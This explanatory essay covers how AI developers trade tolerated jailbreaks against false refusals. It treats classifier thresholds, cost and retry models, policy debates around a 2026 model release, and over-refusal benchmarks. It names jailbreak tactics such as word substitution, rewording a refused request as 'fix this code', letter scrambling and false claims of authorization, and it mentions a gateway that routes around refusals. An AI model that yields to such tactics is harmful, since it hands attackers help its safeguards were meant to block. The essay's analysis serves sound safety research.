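# How AI developers trade tolerated jailbreaks against false refusals

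## The two errors of a safeguard and the threshold that trades them

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and try to keep customers from using them to do serious harm. Their main worries include help with biological or chemical weapons and with breaking into computer systems. A safeguard is anything a developer puts between a request for such help and a useful answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt, and others replace the name of a nerve agent with an innocent word like "water".

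No known safeguard stops every jailbreak. When Anthropic announced one of the stronger defences in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it admitted that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. Blocking more requests would stop more jailbreaks, but it would also block some legitimate users, because harmful and harmless requests often look the same. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about exploiting a heap overflow, a kind of memory bug, which could come from a researcher doing defensive work or a hacking group planning a break-in. A developer that refuses both loses the researcher as a customer, but if it answers both, it helps the hackers. In practice every developer makes both mistakes, and so accepts that some jailbreaks will work, whether or not it announces how many.

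### The layers and their mistakes

Developers use several safeguards together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes the preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection after the fact combined with action against the people responsible.

In refusal training, which happens before release, the developer shows the model examples of requests to decline or rewards it for declining them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, considers it an open question whether such training can be made reliable. Refusal training alone does badly against skilled attackers. An otherwise unprotected Claude model, for example, blocked only 14% of one set of jailbreak prompts that Anthropic generated.

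A safety classifier is a separate system, often a smaller language model, that scores requests and answers for danger and can stop the main model from responding. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes a pair of them. One scores the prompt. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, updating the score with every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through.

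Account monitoring tracks users' behavior over time. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes the usual process, in which a developer flags a user whose requests repeatedly trigger the filter and may then warn them, reduce their access or ban them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) adds a technique that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for problems visible only in aggregate. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar process, in which automated systems flag accounts for further assessment and OpenAI can revoke access.

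Every layer can block legitimate use and let misuse through. Monitoring can ban a working security researcher, and it can miss an attacker who spreads requests over a dozen accounts. For refusal training, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for that model, reports that the model scored 99.78% on requests that broke the rules and refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. The commentary describes the first test as saturated.

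A missed attack is a harmful request that a safeguard lets through. A false refusal is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, declines or hands to a weaker model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) formalizes this for a classifier that either blocks or passes each request. Here y = 1 for a malicious request and y = 0 for a benign one, while f = 1 when the classifier blocks and f = 0 when it passes. The missed-attack rate is the probability that f = 0 given that y = 1. The benign pass rate is the probability that f = 0 given that y = 0, and one minus that is the false-refusal rate. The two error rates have different denominators, so "catches 95%" refers to malicious requests, which are rare, and "refuses 0.05%" refers to benign ones, which make up nearly all requests.

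Published tests often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests, usually made with a jailbreak, that get real help. This rate can be lower than the classifier's missed-attack rate, because the model may still refuse a request the classifier missed or give a uselessly vague answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, counted an answer as harmful only if it scored at least half as well as the answer of a model without safeguards on a checklist of details.

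Developers sometimes block requests that are probably harmless on purpose, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1. It chose a "wider safety margin" for cyber requests, said that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses, and used "false positives" only for uses it had not intended the classifier to block. The customer gets the same refusal either way, and both kinds are false refusals under the definition above. A company can therefore truthfully report fewer false positives while its customers get as many refusals as before.

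### Moving the threshold

A classifier gives each request a danger score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks requests. Suppose a question about growing bacteria scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 lets it through, but lowering the threshold to 0.4 blocks it and every other request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6, regardless of who sent it or why. Some of those requests are attacks, but more are probably homework questions. The classifier can't separate them any further, because any difference it detected is already reflected in their scores.

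A developer can adjust the threshold at will. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which covers a detector for models that take images as well as text, uses 0.4 to favour fewer false refusals and notes that an operator can change the setting without retraining the detector or the model. In its tests, several kinds of unsafe request stayed comparatively easy to tell from safe ones across a range of thresholds and one kind did not, so changing the threshold mostly affects the hard cases.

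Plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless requests blocked, with one point for each threshold, gives a curve. Lowering the threshold moves the system along this curve from blocking nothing to blocking everything, which stops every attack but makes the system useless. For a decent classifier, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest scores belong almost entirely to attacks, then flattens as the remaining attacks share their scores with more and more harmless requests. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

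The shape of the curve depends on which attacks are in the test. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the threshold of a harmfulness scorer called Jev on two sets of harmful prompts. The share of prompts caught changed much less on AdvBench, a widely used set, than on the other, so a developer who tests only on AdvBench may underestimate how much the threshold matters. The paper also warns against choosing the threshold that classifies test prompts best. That threshold was 0.60 on its 970 test prompts, about three quarters of which were harmful. Harmful prompts are much rarer in real traffic, and a threshold that balances the two errors on such a test set can be a poor choice when one request in a hundred thousand is malicious.

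A better classifier shifts the whole curve, so the developer can catch more attacks for the same number of false refusals, block fewer harmless requests for the same number of missed attacks, or improve somewhat on both. Measuring that shift requires holding one error rate fixed. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set competing classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks got through.

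Some of the gains came from letting the classifier judge each answer alongside its prompt. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the prompt that told the model to use the phrase for a chemical reagent. Another gain came from a cascade, in which a low-compute detector uses the main model's internal activity to screen all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needs more compute. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to refuse. Because a flag from the first detector only triggers a second check, its threshold can be very low.

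Combining detectors can also prevent many misses while adding few false refusals. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. Their false refusals add up, so two rates of 0.1% become about 0.2%. But similar classifiers tend to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their internal detector overlapped less with those of an ordinary classifier than the errors of two ordinary classifiers did with each other, and that the mixed pair let fewer attacks through than either detector alone.

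OpenAI claims this sort of shift for a whole model, reporting in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra improved on its predecessor both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding needless refusals. So moving one system's threshold trades one error for the other, but the trade need not hold between systems, and a developer with a poor classifier can do badly on both. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the two errors were almost uncorrelated.

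### When tightening is worth it

However good the curve, the developer still has to choose a point on it. Irregular advises weighing the two errors against each other explicitly, and the textbook way to do that is by expected cost. It needs six quantities:

- N, the number of requests a day
- M, the number of those that are malicious
- D, the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches
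- F, the share of harmless requests that it blocks
- A, the average cost of a malicious request that gets through
- B, the average cost of blocking a harmless one

The daily cost of the two errors is then

M × (1 − D) × A + (N − M) × F × B.

Lowering the threshold raises D by some amount ΔD and F by some amount ΔF. The move pays when

M × ΔD × A > (N − M) × ΔF × B.

The left side is the harm that the newly stopped attacks would have done, and the right side is the harm done by blocking more harmless requests. A developer following the rule keeps tightening the threshold while the left side is larger and stops when the two sides are equal.

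Here is an example in which every input is invented. A service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier can run at a looser threshold, with 0.05% false refusals and 95% of attacks caught, or at a stricter one, with 0.38% and 99%. (Anthropic has published refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.38%, but for two different systems. Treating them as two settings of one classifier is part of the invention.)

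| Setting | Harmless requests blocked per day | Attacks caught | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Looser threshold | about 5,000 | 95 | 5 |
| Stricter threshold | about 38,000 | 99 | 1 |

At the looser threshold, the classifier blocks about 53 harmless requests for each attack it stops. Moving to the stricter threshold blocks about 33,000 more harmless requests and stops 4 more attacks, or about 8,250 harmless requests for each additional attack stopped. Tightening is therefore worthwhile only if an attack does more than 8,250 times as much harm as a false refusal.

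If a false refusal costs one dollar, the average missed attack must do more than $8,250 of damage to clear this bar. Most malicious requests probably do far less. But a request with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $10,000, so whether the average attack clears the bar can depend entirely on a tiny probability that nobody has measured. The number of malicious requests matters just as much. The ratio falls to about 825 if there are 1,000 a day instead of 100, and rises to about 82,500 if there are 10.

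The values of A and B are also debatable. Much of the harm in A falls on people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will set A lower. B is smaller if the blocked customer gets an answer from a weaker model, or can verify their identity to get looser limits.

Sharma and colleagues instead set their thresholds by trying combinations of settings for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed caps on false refusals. For instance, the false refusal rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer WildChat conversations and five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to set off refusals. This method doesn't require estimates of M or A. The caps still imply some exchange rate between attacks and refusals, but the developer doesn't have to state it. The caps also stay the same if the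 number of attackers grows tenfold, whereas the expected-cost rule would have the developer tighten the thresholds.

### Attackers who try again

The example treats a stopped attack as the end of the matter. An attacker who hits a refusal can reword the request and send it again. If each attempt has the same chance m of slipping through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

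1 − (1 − m)^k.

If a classifier catches 95% of attacks, an attacker who makes 60 independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If it catches 99%, that chance falls to about 45%, and the attacker needs roughly 300 attempts to bring it back to 95%. Tightening the threshold therefore helps a good deal against someone who gives up after an hour, but very little against someone who can automate attempts over a weekend.

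Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that automated attack campaigns against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments had a success rate of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. With independent attempts at 4.7% each, the rate would have been about 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The actual rate rises more slowly because some targets give way early while others resist many attempts.

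Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They let the chance of success vary from one harmful request to the next according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large k, the share of requests that yield within k attempts is then about

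1 − c × k^(−α),

where c and α come from the fitted distribution. When many requests have a success chance close to zero, α is small and the climb is slow. Using 100 trial attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

The obvious alternative is to apply the retry formula to each request separately, using its observed success rate. Those predictions were off by 12.04 points on average, and most were too low. If a request never succeeds in 100 trials, the formula gives it a zero chance of success over any number of tries, but some such requests succeed by the thousandth try.

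Ranking attacks by their single-attempt success rates can even put them in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues tested a specially trained attack and one that randomly scrambles letters and capitals against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The trained attack did better on the first attempt, but the scrambling attack had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the scrambling attack had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack.

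Bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make with each account. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer bans an account after five blocked requests. At a 5% miss rate, the attacker has about a 23% chance of getting something through before losing the account, and making 60 attempts takes twelve accounts. Whether that deters anyone depends on how hard accounts are to get. Twelve accounts are easy to get if each requires only an email address, but much harder if the developer checks identity documents, which also leaves a trail.

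For this reason, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by time rather than by the per-attempt rate. A developer hires a red team, people paid to attack the system, and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered per hour of effort. The developer doesn't ban the red team's accounts, since that would waste expensive testing time. Instead, it tells members when they would have been banned and adds hours to their tally. It bases the number of added hours on the results of a separate team that works only on getting around the identity checks.

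The results feed a simple equation. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice could make per unit of time with no safeguards in the way, so that r requests take time r/Q, and let E(r) be the extra time spent evading safeguards over those r requests. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of carrying out the harm after a given time, without safeguards and with them. The attacker ends up with the same chance of success but gets there later, and some attackers quit on the way. How many quit is a matter of expert guesswork, and Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Time does seem the better unit for persistent attackers, because a ban, a slow search for a jailbreak and an identity check all add to the same total.

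An attacker needs help with most of the many steps in building a complicated weapon. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row is then about 0.6%. Retrying helps only if the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one, which novices mostly cannot. In Anthropic's public contest to break its classifiers, participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

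A universal jailbreak, by contrast, is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain. Once someone has one, their attempts no longer succeed or fail independently. The person who finds it may have fifty accounts banned during the search, but anyone who gets the technique second-hand starts with a clean account, so bans do little until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

### Refusals per query and per session

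The retry formula also applies to honest customers. If a classifier blocks 0.25% of harmless queries and a working session runs to 20 queries, the chance of at least one false refusal is 1 − 0.9975^20, or about one session in 20. If an automated agent makes 500 calls per job, even a rate of 0.05% per call means about 22% of jobs are falsely refused at least once.

False refusals cluster by subject, although these figures assume they fall at random. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Clustering means that fewer sessions are affected, but each affected session has more refusals. If a 0.25% query rate came entirely from sessions in which every query was wrongly refused, only 0.25% of sessions would be affected, but those customers would find the product useless. An average over all traffic doesn't show how clustered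 the refusals are, and it can hide quite different refusal rates for users who ask about different subjects.

The unit also matters when comparing published figures. Sharma and colleagues measured their 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, and present it as a large improvement on the earlier figure. If each conversation held eight queries, a number chosen only for illustration, and refusals fell at random, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.4% of conversations.

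## Four views of how much jailbreaking to tolerate

To use the expected-cost rule, a developer has to assign one weight to a missed attack and another to a false refusal. People who build, use and regulate these systems disagree widely about both weights, and some doubt that the developer has to choose between the errors. Most of the argument is among four positions. Security researchers and advocates of open models want developers to refuse much less. Anthropic blocks widely in the most dangerous domains and accepts that minor jailbreaks will happen. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, thinks the market leaves too many models poorly defended and wants a common minimum standard. Researchers who build classifiers expect better engineering, together with checks on who the customer is, to remove most of the conflict between the two errors. These positions overlap, and Anthropic, for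 example, argues for wide blocking, common rules and better engineering.

Much of the debate in 2026 was about one model. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with unusually wide safeguards, and gave a few trusted security organizations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government put both under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30.

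### Refuse less

Katie Moussouris founded the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. She read the Amazon paper after Anthropic asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

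Moussouris thinks this was a defensive request and that the model was right to comply. Defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes, and she argues that removing that ability from a model would make it worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but still judged Fable 5's value to defenders greater than any risk from attackers using the technique. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, cites the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who similarly says that attacking a network and defending it begin with identical steps. If so, a classifier given only the request will keep blocking defenders, however well it is designed.

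The other half of the case is that refusals do little to hinder attackers. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the networking company Cisco, uses the term "safety penalty" for the time a defender loses when a model refuses to take apart malware or explain a working exploit. Attackers can avoid this penalty by downloading an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can run on their own machines, and either choosing one that rarely refuses or stripping out its safety training. Talos concedes that the penalty was once worth accepting, because hosted models reasoned so much better than open ones, but thinks open models have since closed most of the gap. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, made the same complaint to SC Media, saying that policy restricts only defenders.

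This argument lowers A in the expected-cost rule, the harm done by a malicious request that gets through, because A should count only harm that the attacker couldn't have done with another tool. If a free model would have given the same answer an hour later, A is close to zero, and almost any number of false refusals is too many.

Moussouris also cites the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services shipped with weak ciphers that attackers could break. She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that a country weakens its own side when it over-controls a dual-use technology. In her view, the danger lies in the bugs, which remain in the software whether or not a model identifies them.

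This camp's favourite example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Investigators there tried to analyze the intruder's commands with commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), concluded that every defender, "not just a few selected ones", needs powerful models without restrictions. In its more restrained *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an incident, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

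Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew a broader lesson from the same episode. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he compares a language model to a hammer, which a manufacturer can make only so safe. He would rather put the effort into responsible use. He also accuses some people on the other side of stoking fear to win regulations that hamper their open competitors.

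*American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement in which Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

Almost everyone here wants some safeguards. Ng would have models refuse to give detailed directions for hurting people or to help with clearly criminal acts. Moussouris would drop only the guardrails most likely to hinder defenders and raise computing costs. Talos would keep safeguards but let the organization using the model control them. It also suggests a gateway that detects refusals from a hosted model and sends those prompts to an unrestricted one, which would let a security team bypass the developer's chosen refusal threshold.

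Moussouris's case is also almost entirely about computer security, where it is strongest. A defender who finds a bug first can patch it, so wider access to a bug-finding model helps defenders as well as attackers. There is no equally quick fix for a pathogen. Her remarks on biology do little more than mock a bioweapons filter that bee flatulence had set off. Someone could accept everything she argues about code and still want very strict limits on virology.

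### Block widely and accept minor jailbreaks

Anthropic starts from the premise that probably nobody can make a model fully robust. The evidence includes a report by Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the UK AI Security Institute, in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has jailbroken every frontier model it tested, although dedicated engineering has made the work much harder. If some jailbreaks will always exist, a developer can't sensibly aim for none. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

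In its June statement, Anthropic says it wants non-universal jailbreaks to be narrow, so that each unlocks very little, and universal ones to be very hard to find. Monitoring then has to catch any that succeed. To support that monitoring, Anthropic began retaining all customer traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, a policy it admits has hurt it somewhat with customers.

This position depends on the safety margin. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits; ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities; and benign ones. Its classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a margin of benign requests close to them. Anthropic made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A jailbreak that gets an answer to a request within the margin has bypassed the classifier, but the answer is probably harmless. Anthropic calls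 this a minor jailbreak, and it classes every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 up to the end of June as minor, including Amazon's.

A wide margin of false refusals lets a developer tolerate some jailbreaks. Without any margin, it would have to treat every successful jailbreak as a leak of something dangerous. Anthropic went further in biology and chemistry, where at launch it sent most Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It said it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even with overly broad safeguards, and hoped to narrow them later.

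Tolerating some jailbreaks requires a way to tell which ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring each on four criteria:

- how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could get hold of the technique

The worst class would include jailbreaks that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, and Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures against these as soon as it confirms their severity. The June outline gives no weights for combining the scores, which matter for cases like the Amazon technique, "Fix this code." It would score high on availability because it is short and has been widely known since June, but low on capability gain because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

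Other developers seem to accept the basic premise, though they state it less fully. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports OpenAI's warning that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. OpenAI's list of defences for GPT-6 Astra includes detection after the fact, which would be pointless if nothing got past the earlier layers. Anthropic names Google, Amazon and Microsoft as partners in drafting the severity scale, and a company has little use for such a scale unless it expects to leave some jailbreaks for later. Techzine points out that OpenAI is not among the named partners.

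The problem is that the developer grades its own failures. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that the flaw was limited and specific and fell well short of a full jailbreak. He may well have been right, but he had a commercial interest in the model. Shared criteria would help, particularly if someone outside the company applied them.

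A subtler problem with the capability criterion is that it compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, including other AI models. If one developer has poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models count as less severe. Each developer could then reasonably tolerate a little more jailbreaking because the others already do.

### Set a common floor

The economic argument for a minimum standard is that a missed attack can harm outsiders, such as a hospital or a city that isn't the developer's customer. A developer that ignores those losses will tolerate more jailbreaks than the public would want, but one that counts them will refuse more requests and may lose customers to a less scrupulous rival. A rule that binds all developers removes that competitive disadvantage.

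In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that the public's protection depends on the weakest frontier models within reach. An attacker refused by one model tries several others, and either finds one that yields, gives up, or attracts attention. Anthropic can therefore double its safety margin with little effect on an attacker who was going to use Grok. FAR.AI estimates that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold among four leading ones.

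FAR.AI says that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology", and proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand. It based the list entirely on defences that some developers already run in production, so no company can object that the standard is impossible to meet. If a model fails, attackers can break it with techniques that its peers already stop, though passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. Governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test hardest.

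US officials made a cruder version of the argument in June. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". According to The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*, he also said that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, and he found it hard to fathom how a jailbreak of such a weapon could be minor. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities.

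These officials agree with FAR.AI that a company left to itself will favour its product, but they acted against one developer over one report, within about a day, and without a published standard that it had failed. The jailbreak may not have been their only reason, since Semafor's source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

Sacks's position is less clear than his June posts suggest. Ng quotes him, with approval, as saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. That is consistent with the June posts only if the Amazon technique unlocked something that Chinese models couldn't do. Anthropic denied that it did, and named the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 among those that found the same vulnerabilities.

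Several critics of the export controls still want rules. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), US senators criticized the government's "unpredictable approach" and warned that, without consistent policy, customers would move to foreign models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It stands to benefit, because equal rules would make its rivals bear costs that it already bears. Techzine is more suspicious, and warns that a rulebook drafted by Anthropic could lock in the company's advantages.

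Techzine also raises a more damaging objection, asking how anyone would get DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers to follow an American framework. It expects that anyone trying to stop the spread of unrestricted open models would be chasing new ones endlessly. Talos and FAR.AI agree that a refused attacker tries another model, but Talos concludes that developers should loosen the strict models, while FAR.AI concludes that they should tighten the lax ones. Who is right depends on whether a rule can reach the weakest models that are still good enough for an attack. A rule can reach Grok and Gemini, which American companies run on their own servers, but it can't recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

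FAR.AI's argument doesn't require the floor to cover every model, though. A floor still helps if hosted models are better than downloadable ones, or if each extra refusal gives an attacker another chance to quit or get caught. But it helps less as open models catch up with the leading ones.

### Engineer the conflict away

Some of the people who work most closely with the classifiers think the argument gives too much weight to a shrinking trade-off. Anthropic's researchers have cut false refusals from nearly half of ordinary traffic, in an early prototype, to well under one query in a thousand. At that rate, most customers would never see a false refusal, and a developer could be strict about weapons without often refusing harmless requests such as homework questions.

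OpenAI makes a parallel argument about how to train the model itself. With GPT-5, in 2025, it introduced "safe completions", a training method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. Earlier training had pushed models either to comply in full or to refuse. OpenAI argues that this choice works badly for dual-use questions because the model has to guess the asker's intent. A model trained to focus on the safety of its answer can explain the general science and leave out the steps that would help someone do harm.

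Neither method helps much when attackers and defenders need the same detailed answer. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who told his models he was working on an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, repeated that he had permission, and got what he wanted. Lawfare concludes that the request alone isn't enough to tell legitimate security work from crime.

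Access control is meant to supply that context. A developer checks who a customer is and what they do, then loosens the safeguards for that customer alone. Mythos 5 works this way for security organizations, and Anthropic planned a separate program that would give selected biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still on. For everyone else, Anthropic switches blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It considers this far better than an outright refusal, and said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch.

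If all this works, verified defenders get the full model and the public rarely meets a refusal, which removes much of the case for refusing less. Moussouris and Delangue don't believe it will work for most defenders. Moussouris expects that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, including many that need help badly, and Delangue made the same complaint with the remark about "a few selected ones". A company under attack also can't wait for someone to approve its application. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through the company's systems over a weekend.

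Developers also can't produce better classifiers on demand. When the government insisted on a fix for the Amazon technique, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time, but admitted that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Over two weeks, at least, the company could increase robustness only by accepting more false refusals.

FAR.AI agrees with the engineers that defences exist for every weakness it found, but its results pose a different problem for them. Two of the four developers it tested hadn't deployed enough of these defences to stop an attacker from breaking their models for under $300. Better safeguards get deployed only if someone wants them enough to pay for them, and a research paper can't create that motive.

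### Where they part

The disagreement is partly about how many more harmless requests a developer has to block to stop one more attack. A small number would favour the engineers. A common floor would then add few false refusals, and defenders would have less to complain about. If the number stays high even for the best classifiers, the developer has to choose between Anthropic's wide blocking and Moussouris's call to loosen up. The number may well differ by subject. A developer might separate nerve-agent synthesis from ordinary chemistry fairly cleanly and still fail to separate fixing code from attacking it, so Anthropic and Moussouris could both be right about different domains.

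Another dispute is whether refusals drive customers away. If they do, caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, which is the main reason to think that developers need a rule to protect them from each other. Heavy losses would also strengthen the case for refusing less, provided that the customers leave for models with weaker safeguards or none. If customers complain but stay, Anthropic could keep its wide margin indefinitely, and a developer with weak safeguards could hardly blame competition for them.

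Who bears the cost of a jailbreak matters most to advocates of a floor, because their economic argument fails if the developer pays, whether through lawsuits, lost contracts or government action. Anthropic's best public model was off the market for nearly three weeks in June, a heavy penalty for a jailbreak that the company considered minor. If such penalties are common and roughly match the harm, developers have enough reason to set sensible standards themselves, as Anthropic proposes to do. If outsiders bear most of the damage, those standards will be too lax without a rule. If attackers could have done the same damage with a free model, the jailbreak added little harm, and the people who want fewer refusals have the better case.

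The last dispute is whether developers base the level of jailbreaking they tolerate on any catastrophic-misuse threshold. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability, named in a developer's safety framework or in a rule, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic's position is most persuasive if someone can work out from the harm a model at the threshold could do the minimum time or money that a universal jailbreak must take an attacker. Evidence that complaints and competition had determined the tolerated levels instead would favour a common floor. If the models fall short of the thresholds because they add little to what attackers can already do, that would favour refusing less.

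Setting a floor still requires an answer to this question. FAR.AI based its standard on what the better-defended developers already do, so the standard is achievable, but it is tied to current practice and includes no estimate of how much protection would be enough. The engineers also need an answer, because without one they can't tell when a classifier is good enough for the developer to narrow its safety margin.

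## How much helpfulness does jailbreak resistance cost?

Tests of models from 2023 and 2024 suggested that resisting attacks makes models much less helpful. Anthropic's newer classifiers seem to have made this loss very small, at least for questions about weapons in everyday user traffic. But the older and newer tests used different prompts, attackers and definitions of a successful attack, which may explain part of the improvement.

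### Evidence that safety costs helpfulness

Over-refusal is hard to measure because models wrongly refuse very few ordinary prompts. Researchers therefore write harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, an early set from 2023, has 250 handwritten ones, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Meta's open model Llama-3-70b answered nearly all 250 properly, so they set out to produce harder prompts in bulk.

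Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each one into five prompts meant to look alarming but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and 80,000 passed by majority vote. A harder subset of about 1,000 contains only prompts that several leading models had refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts is used to identify models that answer everything.

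Cui and colleagues ran 32 models from 2023 and 2024 on the hard subset and the harmful set. They ranked the models by how often they refused each kind of prompt, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude models refused most of both kinds, while Mistral's models refused few harmless prompts but answered more harmful ones. Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same trade-off. Between an early 2023 release and one from 2024, refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the later version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Google's Gemini went from refusing 10% of the harmless prompts to refusing 88%, and became much safer.

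The 0.89 correlation is now out of date, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found a correlation near zero. Even in 2024 there were exceptions. GPT-4 was much safer than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo and refused about as few harmless prompts. A correlation across companies is also weak evidence of how much helpfulness any one company would lose by tightening its safeguards. It partly reflects how cautious each company chooses to be, because more cautious companies refuse more prompts of every kind.

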